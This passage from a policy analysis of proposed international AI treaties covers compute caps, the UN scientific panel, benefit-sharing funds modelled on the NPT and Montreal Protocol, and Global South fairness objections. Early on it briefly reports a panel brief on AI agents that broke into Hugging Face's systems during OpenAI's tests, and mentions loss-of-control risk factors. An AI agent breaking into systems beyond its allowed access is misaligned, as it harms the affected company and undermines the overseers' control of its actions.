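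NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended a more ambitious option, a framework agreement with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common way to evaluate frontier models. The agreement would also protect national sovereignty, which might make it easier to accept than a global cap.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) attributes the Dialogue's legitimacy to its inclusion of all countries on formally equal terms, but says this also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. A majority could go ahead without the leading states, as 122 countries did when they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. An AI treaty without the United States and China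 would similarly not cover most frontier training.

The Scientific Panel has worked faster. Its 40 independent experts produced a preliminary report covering seven domains in three months and released it on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). On 21 September, the panel published a brief on AI agents that, during OpenAI's tests of them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At that pace, an annual review of a compute threshold looks feasible, although the largest training runs could grow fivefold between reviews.

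The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI might not endorse the threshold it was asked to review. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, the panel concluded that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents. An agent's danger depends partly on the tools and networks it can reach, which training compute does not measure.

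The review would also make the panel's work more political, because a change in the threshold could decide which companies had to stop training. Governments would then have much more reason to pressure the experts or fight over their appointment. The United States was already one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

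Stauffacher's term "threshold review" could mean that the panel decides the new figure or only recommends it. If the panel decided, 40 unelected experts could change binding duties for the United States and China, which neither government is likely to allow. If it recommended a figure and the parties voted, non-leading states would gain a share in the decision and evidence that did not come from American or Chinese officials. The MIRI draft could also use the panel as an adviser and require the council to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the panel's advice. This would leave both vetoes intact but make them more embarrassing to use.

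## What non-leading states would receive in return

A state with no vote on the compute cap might still join through an access bargain, in which it accepts limits in return for technology, computing capacity or money. The two sides usually deliver at different times. Under the MIRI draft, a new party must stop large training runs immediately and register its chip clusters within 120 days, but a promised data centre or grant would come later, if at all. By then the party would have little left to bargain with, especially since it would have to surrender those clusters to leave.

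A credible bargain must specify who owes the benefit, when it is due, who pays for it, and what a party may do if the benefit never arrives. None of the draft AI treaties specifies all four.

### How firm each promise is

Miotti's treaty contains one of the loosest promises. Its parties agree to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This duty would apply equally to Kenya and the United States, and the article specifies no sum, date or recipient. A dissatisfied party could ask for consultations or withdraw with six months' notice. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan to share MAGIC's benefits equitably among its members is similarly open-ended.

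Promises of good faith are hard to enforce in court. In 2014, the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The court dismissed all three in 2016 without ruling on the promise itself, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed the cases.

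Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join, and using economic sanctions only if needed. In the articles of their draft, the main benefit is permission to own or run AI chips that need supervision, which only parties would have. The Technical Body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. They call it a positive incentive that parties could make and hold chips without provoking a "protective response", which under the draft could mean sabotage or an air strike.

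Most states can already buy and run AI chips, so a treaty's permission to do so benefits them only in comparison with staying outside after others have joined. That may be a strong reason to sign, but it works more like a threat than a reward. This incentive is also weaker for a state that owns few chips, because non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries.

A country allowed to buy chips might still be unable to get them. Article VI lets the American and Chinese council limit the world's annual chip production to roughly what is needed for replacements and modest expansion, and the draft has no rule for dividing that output. A country that wanted to grow from 2,000 chips to 20,000 would bid against American and Chinese companies replacing millions. To make its own chips, it would need both governments to approve the sale of the equipment.

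The draft also does not give parties a right to use anyone else's models. Under Article XIII, when the Technical Body tests a newly trained model, other parties get no access to it unless its owner agrees. This confidentiality rule does not stop owners from sharing, but no other article requires them to, so an American company could refuse to serve a country that had met all its obligations.

Belfield also makes access to advanced chips the main reason to join, but a state would have to pay for both the chips and the regulator it needs to qualify to import them.

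*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) goes further towards compensation. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them. States that stood to gain most from AI would have to fund programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. This tiered obligation would fall more heavily on the leading states. Recipients would help design the programmes from the start and could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting models, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash.

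O'Keefe leaves the funding unresolved. The penalties would fall mainly on recipients. The coalition could expel a recipient that broke the safety rules and cut off its hardware, but it could hardly expel the United States for failing to pay, because the arrangement depends on American control of chips.

Stauffacher argues that access has to be "real, funded, and early", and that governments should negotiate it together with the binding limits, partly to answer the complaint that the leaders are stopping others from following them. Countries would get help adapting open models and would share regional computing centres modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Development banks would also fund open models that anyone could use. Stauffacher does not give a total for the funding or propose a penalty for failing to deliver. One suggested source of money is the next funding round of the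 International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. If donors did not increase that fund, a country might get its AI programme instead of a clinic or a power line.

| Draft | Benefit | Who would provide it | If it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Good-faith work on spreading benefits | Every party | Consultation or withdrawal |
| Scher and colleagues | Permission to own and buy supervised chips | Parties that sell chips, with the Technical Body's approval | Complaint to the council |
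| Belfield | Permission to import advanced chips | Chip-exporting members | New assessment by the agency |
| O'Keefe | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | States that gain most from AI | No stated remedy |
| Stauffacher | Adapted open models, regional centres, public models | Donor governments and development banks | No stated remedy |

### Technical cooperation under the nuclear treaty

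Stauffacher and O'Keefe warn against repeating the nuclear bargain, which many people in the Global South think richer countries failed to honour. Article IV of the NPT promises help with peaceful nuclear technology but sets no amount or deadline. Much of the help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. In the 1990s, the programme helped rid Zanzibar's main island of tsetse flies by releasing sterilised males.

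Governments set an annual target for the programme's fund and then contribute voluntarily. According to the IAEA, the target for 2024 was €96 million. Of the agency's 177 members, 111 paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The fund probably fell short by much less than those numbers suggest, because the richest countries have the largest shares. But even the full €96 million, divided equally among the roughly 150 countries in the programme, would give each only about €640,000, enough to buy a little over 20 H100s at 2025 prices.

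Nuclear inspections, by contrast, are funded mainly from the IAEA's regular budget, to which every member must contribute. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades because it makes funding for inspections more secure than funding for assistance.

The benefits also depend little on joining the NPT. Any IAEA member can apply for technical cooperation, including Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. India could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. A country that had renounced nuclear weapons partly to get such access could reasonably feel that it had given up too much for it.

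Donors see the programme more favourably. *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (EEAS, 2026) describes its role as vital, especially for the least developed countries. Even if the programme is useful, it may be much smaller than what those countries expected in return for a permanent restriction.

### The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent. In 1990, its parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly CFCs. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined within two years. The fund began work in 1991, eight years before the first limits on developing countries' CFC use took effect.

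The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets rose from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. They total about $6.2 billion, although this may count some money twice because unspent funds can carry over. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The Fund was only partly responsible, since industry also developed affordable substitutes and the treaty restricted trade with non-members.

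The Fund has since expanded to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate and that governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties had met their first HFC targets. The Fund had approved plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, an average of about $1.9 million per country.

The promise of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund was more credible than that of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it covered a specific cost. If a refrigerator factory has to change chemicals, the Fund pays the agreed extra cost of the conversion, which engineers can estimate and auditors can check. There is no similar way to calculate how much nuclear cooperation a country is owed.

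Parties also get an expert estimate of what developing countries need before they negotiate each three-year budget. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*, they asked the treaty's technical and economic panel to prepare the estimate for 2027–2029. Delegates spent most of the first day of talks in Bangkok in July 2026 on the budget, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026).

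Developing countries have real control over the Multilateral Fund's money. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority of both the developing and the developed members. The Fund reports that the committee recently made evaluation more independent of the staff who monitor projects, which should help donors and recipients trust the results.

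The treaty also allows a developing country that cannot comply for lack of promised funding or technology to notify the other parties, who then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. This gives donors a reason to pay, because underfunding could leave more of the damaging chemicals in use.

Even this system does not guarantee enough money, because donors can agree to less than the expert panel's estimate, though the gap is public. The panel put the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the final negotiations in Kigali. Governments settled on $695 million, or 57% of the lower estimate, and only $360 million of it was new. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the $335 million carried over suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing slowing projects.

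### An ozone-style fund for AI

A similar fund could pay for running the treaty in non-leading states. In the earlier inspection example, the assumed cost of the smallest workable national agency was $2 million a year. If 150 states each needed that much, the fund would need $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years. That is close to the Multilateral Fund's 2024–2026 budget, so governments have raised such sums before.

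The money could come from a levy on chips instead of annual contributions. At 2025 prices, a 1% charge on sales of a million H100-equivalents a year would raise about $310 million. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body must already approve every transfer of AI chips, so it could withhold approval until the seller paid. Governments would find such a levy harder to evade than a voluntary pledge.

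Compensation for lost opportunities is much harder to calculate. A refrigerator factory that changes chemicals can still make refrigerators, but a laboratory barred from training a large model has no legal way to make an equally capable one. Because nobody can say what the banned model would have been worth, negotiators would have to agree on a sum without an engineer's estimate. A state that had been close to training such models would expect more than a state with no chips.

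The ozone treaty's protection for underfunded countries would be dangerous in an AI treaty if it suspended a ban on large training runs. Such a treaty could excuse late paperwork, but any penalty for unpaid money would have to fall on the state that owed it. Under the UN Charter, for example, a member two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United States and China would be unlikely to risk their vetoes this way, but they might accept a requirement to deposit the first three years' money before the treaty took effect. This could delay the treaty, but it would remove much of the risk that other states comply first and then receive nothing.

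### Open models are available without a treaty

Governments already have some of the access these drafts promise. Any government can download and adapt open models such as R1 and Apertus without accepting limits on its own training. Funding more open models, as Stauffacher proposes, could do a lot for development but give states little reason to join a treaty, because non-parties could use the models too.

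Help with using the models would be easier to reserve for parties. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model such as the larger Apertus takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a run of 10²² FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows without approval, could cover about 24 billion tokens. Many languages have far less digital text than that. A government might therefore gain more from money to collect text and recordings in its languages, which compute limits would not restrict, than from more chips.

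A strict cap could also reduce the supply of free models. A company can give away an older model today because it expects to have a better one to sell soon. Under a lasting ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, it could not build a larger successor, so its best closed model would stay valuable for longer and it would have less reason to give that model away. Copies of existing open models would remain, but non-leading states could no longer expect a better one every few months.

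That loss would justify compensation more strongly than the lack of access does today. Leading states could guarantee affordable use of their closed models for, say, ten years. They could also release the models, but could not take them back if someone later found a dangerous use. Stauffacher's threshold would cause a much smaller loss, since even its lower figure would let developers train and release models with 25 times the compute of DeepSeek's R1.

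Miotti's treaty would require the most from governments for very little in return. Its ban on possession would make them give up open models they can now use for free, in exchange for a promise to work in good faith on sharing safer ones.

### Donated chips and inspections

O'Keefe warns that a state could receive computing capacity or a model under the agreement, then withdraw and keep it. Access to models running abroad avoids this because the supplier can cut it off. But that risk makes the access less valuable to a hospital or ministry that relies on it.

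Computing hosted abroad can also fail without anyone deciding to withdraw it. Stauffacher describes how strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not involved in the fighting. A state might therefore prefer chips on its own territory.

Under the MIRI draft, even a modest donation of servers could subject the recipient to inspections. Three eight-chip H100 servers, costing about $750,000 at 2025 prices, would together exceed the 16-chip limit. The recipient would then have the same registration and monitoring duties as any other owner of a covered cluster. The Technical Body could also require equipment that would let the American and Chinese council switch off the chips remotely.

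At the $50,000 per cluster per year assumed earlier, monitoring would cost $200,000 over four years, more than a quarter of the gift's value. The share would be tiny for a donation of thousands of chips. A donor could cover the monitoring cost, or give no more than 16 chips to a country that had no others nearby.

Inspections alone are not a good reason to refuse the gifted chips. Many non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspectors because they want a reactor, and chips that a country bought for itself would come under the same AI rules. A government might object more to the power that two foreign states would have over how it used the gifted chips.

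This would matter most for a regional computing centre. A centre with 2,000 H100-equivalents working together at the speed assumed earlier would reach 10²² FLOP in about 83 minutes and 10²⁴ in about six days. Scientists from every participating country would need American and Chinese approval for fairly ordinary adaptation work. The Technical Body could ease this by presuming approval for adapting listed open models. Under Stauffacher's threshold, the binding rules would hardly affect the same centre, because it would need about 19 months of continuous training to reach even 10²⁶ FLOP.

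A regional centre would also need reliable electricity, fast connections and engineers. Stauffacher wants donors to fund these together, because donated hardware is useless without them, and recommends distributing infrastructure to limit the damage from war. Several small centres would be harder to disable than one large one, but each would need its own staff and inspections. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body could also make a party merge its sites.

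## Fairness objections from the Global South

A government could receive every chip and grant a treaty promised and still object to joining on unequal terms. Four objections recur: limits on training would lock in the leaders' advantage; the states that created the risk should be responsible for containing it; most states would have to follow rules they did not help write; and privileged states have broken earlier promises, above all the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament.

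The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It overlaps only partly with the non-leading states. Norway and Japan are non-leading but rich, while China is a leading state that counts itself part of the Global South. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, found these countries too varied to act as one bloc. They distinguish four types by what each state is able to do and what it wants:

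| Type | Examples | Main aim in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and most other African Union members | AI for farming, health and education |
| Rule-balancing | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia | Flexible regional guidelines |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Their own models, computing centres and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Ready-made rules and outside support |

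The same treaty would affect these groups differently. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would bar a successor that used as much compute, but it would not restrict anything Fiji is doing. Cai and Guan expect loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing, rather than a united position across the Global South.

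### India's case against "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an article in the journal Foreign Affairs (Singh, 1998). His premise was that all countries' security interests are equally legitimate. The nuclear powers kept their weapons and used them to protect their allies, so they evidently believed that deterrence worked. Singh saw no reason why it should work for them and not for India. He concluded that the world should either disarm completely or give every country equal security.

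Singh used "nuclear apartheid" to mean these different standards of security, of which the NPT's two classes were only one part. In Singh's account, Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australia had a nuclear power's protection, while Africa and southern Asia did not. India had also tried the other remedy, calling for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and a phased elimination of all nuclear weapons in 1988.

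Some critics doubted that principle had much to do with India's nuclear tests. The South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was militarily safer than it had been a decade earlier and dismissed talk of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the decision to a strong public desire for international recognition and a new consensus that the weapons were essential to security.

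These motives affect what would satisfy a government that uses Singh's argument, though they do not make the argument wrong. An argument for equal treatment supports disarmament as much as it supports joining the nuclear powers, and India joined them. Singh's article went on to describe India as a nuclear-weapon state. The 2008 trade exemption then gave India some of the privileges of that status, while Pakistan got no such exemption. An AI treaty could repeat this by offering India a seat on the governing council while leaving Kenya's status unchanged.

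Writers on AI use the nuclear comparison in opposite ways. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes proposals modeled on the NPT's exchange of restraint for technology, including one for a new "Grand Bargain" that would begin with American–Chinese talks. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, treats the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s as a precedent for AI and asks whether the Global South will own AI or merely rent it. Opinion in the Global South is also divided on the nuclear treaty itself. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* says the non-proliferation system has proved durable, although it considers the current prospects less promising.

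### Locking in the leaders' advantage

The leading states reached their position by training ever larger models under no international limit. A treaty would now forbid other states to do the same, which some will see as unfair. Stauffacher warns that most nations will reject a treaty that looks like pulling up the ladder.

United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* explains how an early lead grows. Data improves models, better models bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more data and computing. This strengthens the complaint about how the leaders got ahead, but it also supports the best reply, that latecomers would fall even further behind without a limit.

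Most countries could hardly have taken this route anyway. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. Cai and Guan report that the United States accounted for 83% of private AI investment in 2025, or $285.9 billion of $344.7 billion. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates and concludes that complete AI sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China.

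This reply works less well for the few countries that were catching up. It also addresses only what countries would have built, when part of the grievance is about what they are allowed to build. A government can reasonably resent a ban on something it would probably never have managed to do.

Safety rules can also favour leading states without banning anything. United Nations University warns that strict rules could shut firms from developing countries out of major markets because these firms lack the lawyers and engineers to prove that their products are safe. A rule with a low threshold, such as Miotti's at 10²¹ FLOP, carries more of this risk than one that covers only frontier models. Money for testing and legal help would reduce the risk but would not help with a ban on training.

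Leading states make the lock-in argument too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (Uribe Terán 2025, *The AI Race*). Vance was opposing regulation in general, and without regulation the American incumbents would be free to extend their lead. China may feel the grievance more sincerely. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that China had missed the industrial revolution, then suffered a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and did not intend to miss out again (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). China could therefore be the first to raise the lock-in objection to an American proposal to freeze AI at its current level.

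### Making those who created the risk carry the duties

American and Chinese developers made nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list. Under the polluter-pays principle, their governments should bear the burden of containing any danger from those models and their successors. A country that has trained no such model would then have no obligations, and any duty the treaty gave it would shift part of the leaders' burden onto it.

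The objection applies much more strongly to a treaty's costs than to its limits on training. A factory owner who has poisoned a river owes a clean-up because the damage has happened. A ban on dangerous training concerns damage that nobody has yet done, and an uncontrollable system would be as dangerous in Kenya as in California. Kenya's clean record is therefore no reason to let a foreign company carry out a banned run there. But the same reasoning does not require Kenya to pay for its own inspectors, and a treaty could have the leading states pay instead.

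Blame is also harder to assign for AI than for a polluted river. Taiwanese factories made the chips with Dutch machines, Gulf governments host and finance data centres, and customers in nearly every country pay for the models. A levy on chip sales would spread the cost along this chain without negotiators having to decide who was at fault.

The NPT is open to this objection, since it requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections because of weapons that other states built. The MIRI draft partly answers the objection, because the leading states would pay for the central agency but not for other parties' national agencies.

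### Rules that most states did not write

In September 2024, a UN advisory body compared seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Stauffacher still used the figure of 118 in July 2026, but it measures membership in a few groups made up mostly of rich countries and predates the UN Global Dialogue, which most countries attended.

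Attendance does not bring much influence, however. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the greatest voice in forums such as the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding, and the least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements, where decisions have more force. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, similarly complains that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing leaves other countries little say over AI.

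This objection rests on the belief that a rule is legitimate only if those who must follow it had a fair part in making it. Defenders of a treaty written by a few states can answer that nobody has to sign it. That is a good answer when a state can refuse without serious consequences, but pressure can make the consequences of refusing severe.

Singh raised this problem over the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Negotiators added a clause that barred the treaty from taking effect without India and 43 other named states. Singh called the clause coercive because it put pressure on India to accept a treaty it had already rejected. Legally, though, the clause placed no duty on India and let it block the treaty, which has still not taken effect. A state that refused to join the MIRI agreement would be in a much weaker position, because it would face the draft's penalties for outsiders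 and could not block the agreement.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for including more states is practical. An effective regime has to be global, partly because dangerous actors can move or hide their location. This gives bargaining power to a country where a banned project might go, such as a Gulf state with a million chips, but little to Fiji, whose absence would hardly weaken the treaty. Fiji's claim to a vote rests on fairness alone, since the rules would bind it and their failure could harm it.

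A vote is also of little use to a government that cannot judge the evidence. Cai and Guan would measure inclusion by whether developing countries can evaluate models, regulate what their public bodies buy, build datasets and get computing power. If the parties had to vote on raising a compute cap, a ministry with no AI specialists would probably follow the advice of an ally or a company. Neighbouring countries could share experts, but, as Cai and Guan point out, the countries that most need to act together are the least able to pay for it.

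### The record of Article VI

The NPT took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide how long to extend it. Non-nuclear-weapon states could have used that decision to demand a timetable for disarmament. In 1995, they instead agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, alongside principles calling for a test ban by 1996 and progressive cuts in nuclear arsenals. Singh called the extension a fatal setback because it made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever.

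The International Court of Justice strengthened the critics' case in July 1996, when it advised unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them. The test ban treaty opened for signature that September, but the United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. At the NPT's review conference in 2000, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The five states have never opened joint negotiations on eliminating them, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text.

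Defenders of the nuclear-weapon states can point to the fall in warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the cuts came from the United States and Russia. China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, and New START expired in February 2026. The American and Soviet talks arguably fulfilled the part of Article VI about ending the arms race. Nothing comparable has happened on complete disarmament, so the complaint about that part is justified.

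Critics conclude that states with special rights in an AI treaty would treat their promises the way the nuclear states treated theirs under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drafters can weaken that inference by making the leading states act first. Article VI had no starting date and no inspectors. Under a uniform ban, American and Chinese companies would have to stop frontier training as soon as the treaty took effect, and inspectors could check that they had.

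Other promises would still depend on trust. The leading states could delay the access they had offered, or vote to give themselves exceptions. A statement of goodwill in a preamble does not prevent this. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its parties as "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, which states an aim but does not require anyone to provide anything.

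The 1995 decision suggests a safeguard. A treaty could make the leading states' special powers lapse after ten years unless a majority of the other parties renewed them, while keeping the ban permanent. This would give the other parties some leverage without threatening to let dangerous training resume. The United States and China would dislike the clause, and either might prepare to leave as the deadline approached. But the clause would give them a reason to keep their promises in the meantime.

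### The objections against four treaty designs

Each objection applies more strongly to some designs than to others. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website is close to a uniform ban with equal votes, while the MIRI draft of November 2025 combines the same ban with a two-member council.

| Objection | Uniform ban, one vote each | High threshold for all | Leading states exempt from the ban | Uniform ban, two-state council |
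|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Partly valid: leaders stop but keep their old models | Weak for now | Fully valid | Partly valid: the council could also exempt its own members |
| Those who created the risk should carry the duties | Valid for costs, weak for the ban | Largely met | Fully valid | Valid for national costs |
| No part in the rules | Largely met after joining | Depends on who sets the threshold | Valid unless all states helped to write the exemption | Fully valid |
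| Broken promises | Largely met on limits | Depends on promised aid | Fully valid | Met on limits, valid for the council's restraint |

A ban that also binds the leading states would avoid India's objection to unequal nuclear limits. In some ways it would be what India asked for, since every state would give up the most dangerous systems together. But India also objected to a closed club of powerful states, and the MIRI council would have fewer members than the Security Council's five permanent ones.

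A high threshold attracts fewer objections than a ban set at a low one because it barely restricts non-leading states today. But these states would complain of lock-in again if the threshold had not changed by the time their own developers reached it. By then, the leading states might have trained several more generations of models.

A treaty could also reverse the tiers and limit only the leading states. This would satisfy anyone who raised the lock-in objection or wanted the states that created the risk to carry the duties. But it would create the compute havens that Belfield warns of, and people living in those havens would face the danger without any right to outside inspection.

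### Whether a shared danger answers the objections

Supporters of a strict treaty can reply that a catastrophe would harm non-leading states too. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, and countries with few hospitals might suffer most. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same concern in its title. *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026) argued that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence.

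India's history suggests that this reply will not persuade everyone. Singh agreed that a world without nuclear weapons would make all countries safer, yet defended India's refusal to join the NPT, arguing that the treaty divided states unfairly. A country can have good reason to object to how an agreement shares out the burdens even if it benefits from the agreement.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, a strict cap that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of the population by one percentage point would save 50,000 lives on average. If the cap also delayed by five years an AI-designed treatment that would have prevented 5,000 deaths a year, the delay would lead to 25,000 deaths. The cap would still save more lives than it lost, but if it lowered the risk by only half a point, the gains and losses would be equal. Nobody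 knows the real figures, and poor countries could lose more from a delay because more of their people die of treatable diseases.

Cai and Guan find that most Global South countries tend to prioritize public health, early warnings for farmers, education and digital identity rather than catastrophic risk from frontier models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India was more immediately concerned with wider adoption and managing its consequences than with a slowdown at the frontier.

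The shared danger weakens the lock-in objection, because it gives latecomers their own reason to accept a limit. But it strengthens the complaint about representation. If an American or Chinese training run could kill people in Nigeria, Nigeria has a strong claim to a say in whether the run goes ahead.

### What governments and regional bodies asked for

Several governments set out positions on AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. They mostly asked for oversight, access and a role in decisions, without proposing a limit on training compute.

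On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a joint declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Türkiye also belong to the Global South under broad definitions. The other signatory countries were Canada, Australia and European states. No government from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands appeared on the published list, though others could still sign.

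The United States and China did not sign the declaration. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the signatories, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A day after the declaration appeared, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

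The declaration calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release a model. It says governments should ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and should avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. It also says UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The declaration does not sort states into classes, nor does it specify who would vote in the institution or who would pay for the expertise.

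India was more direct about representation. On 22 September, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries that they were in the front row of the global crisis but in the "back row of decision-making". IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026) reported that he also wanted these countries to share AI tools and depend less on the North for technology. webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) reported that four days later he told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI system, including by developing its own models.

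That position fits a high threshold much better than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would prevent India from building large national models. India still acknowledges the dangers of AI. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) reported that Jaishankar also called for countries to address them. At the Paris summit in 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for collective global standards and for access in places that lack computing power, data and money.

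Regional bodies have mostly written about development. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy connects AI to Agenda 2063, the union's long-term development plan, and prioritizes education, health and agriculture. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has a voluntary guide that leaves each member free to set its own rules. Cai and Guan think this partly protects small states from having to choose between American, European and Chinese rules, but a voluntary guide could not enforce a compute cap.

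Larger groupings have put more emphasis on who controls the technology. The Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries at the UN, rejected technological monopolies in its Havana Declaration of 2023. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, called for AI governance centred on the UN and for help for developing countries to build capacity. Because China belongs to BRICS and usually negotiates alongside the Group of 77, these groups can press the United States for equal treatment more easily than they can press China.

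Singapore made the most specific proposal for a treaty. On 26 September, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He wanted any lasting approach to give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models, the most money or the most weapons. A new institution might also set technical standards for AI, as existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise called for a common legal framework.

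Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money companies had at stake. Singapore's proposal therefore points towards testing, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they go wrong, rather than a ban on large training runs.

A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and usually leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Every state could help negotiate the founding text, as states did with the 1992 climate convention, but a few powerful governments could still write the later agreement that sets the limits. To give all states a lasting say, the convention would have to specify from the start who may propose, adopt and amend those limits.

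## The case for concentrating on a few compute-rich states

Negotiating a framework convention with every state could take years, and most of those states have too few chips for anyone to train a frontier model there. Some drafters would therefore start with the states that have enough. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so only someone with a large data centre can do it.
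2. Most such data centres are in a few countries or belong to companies based there.
3. An agreement among those countries would therefore cover most of the risk, and only a few governments would have to accept it.

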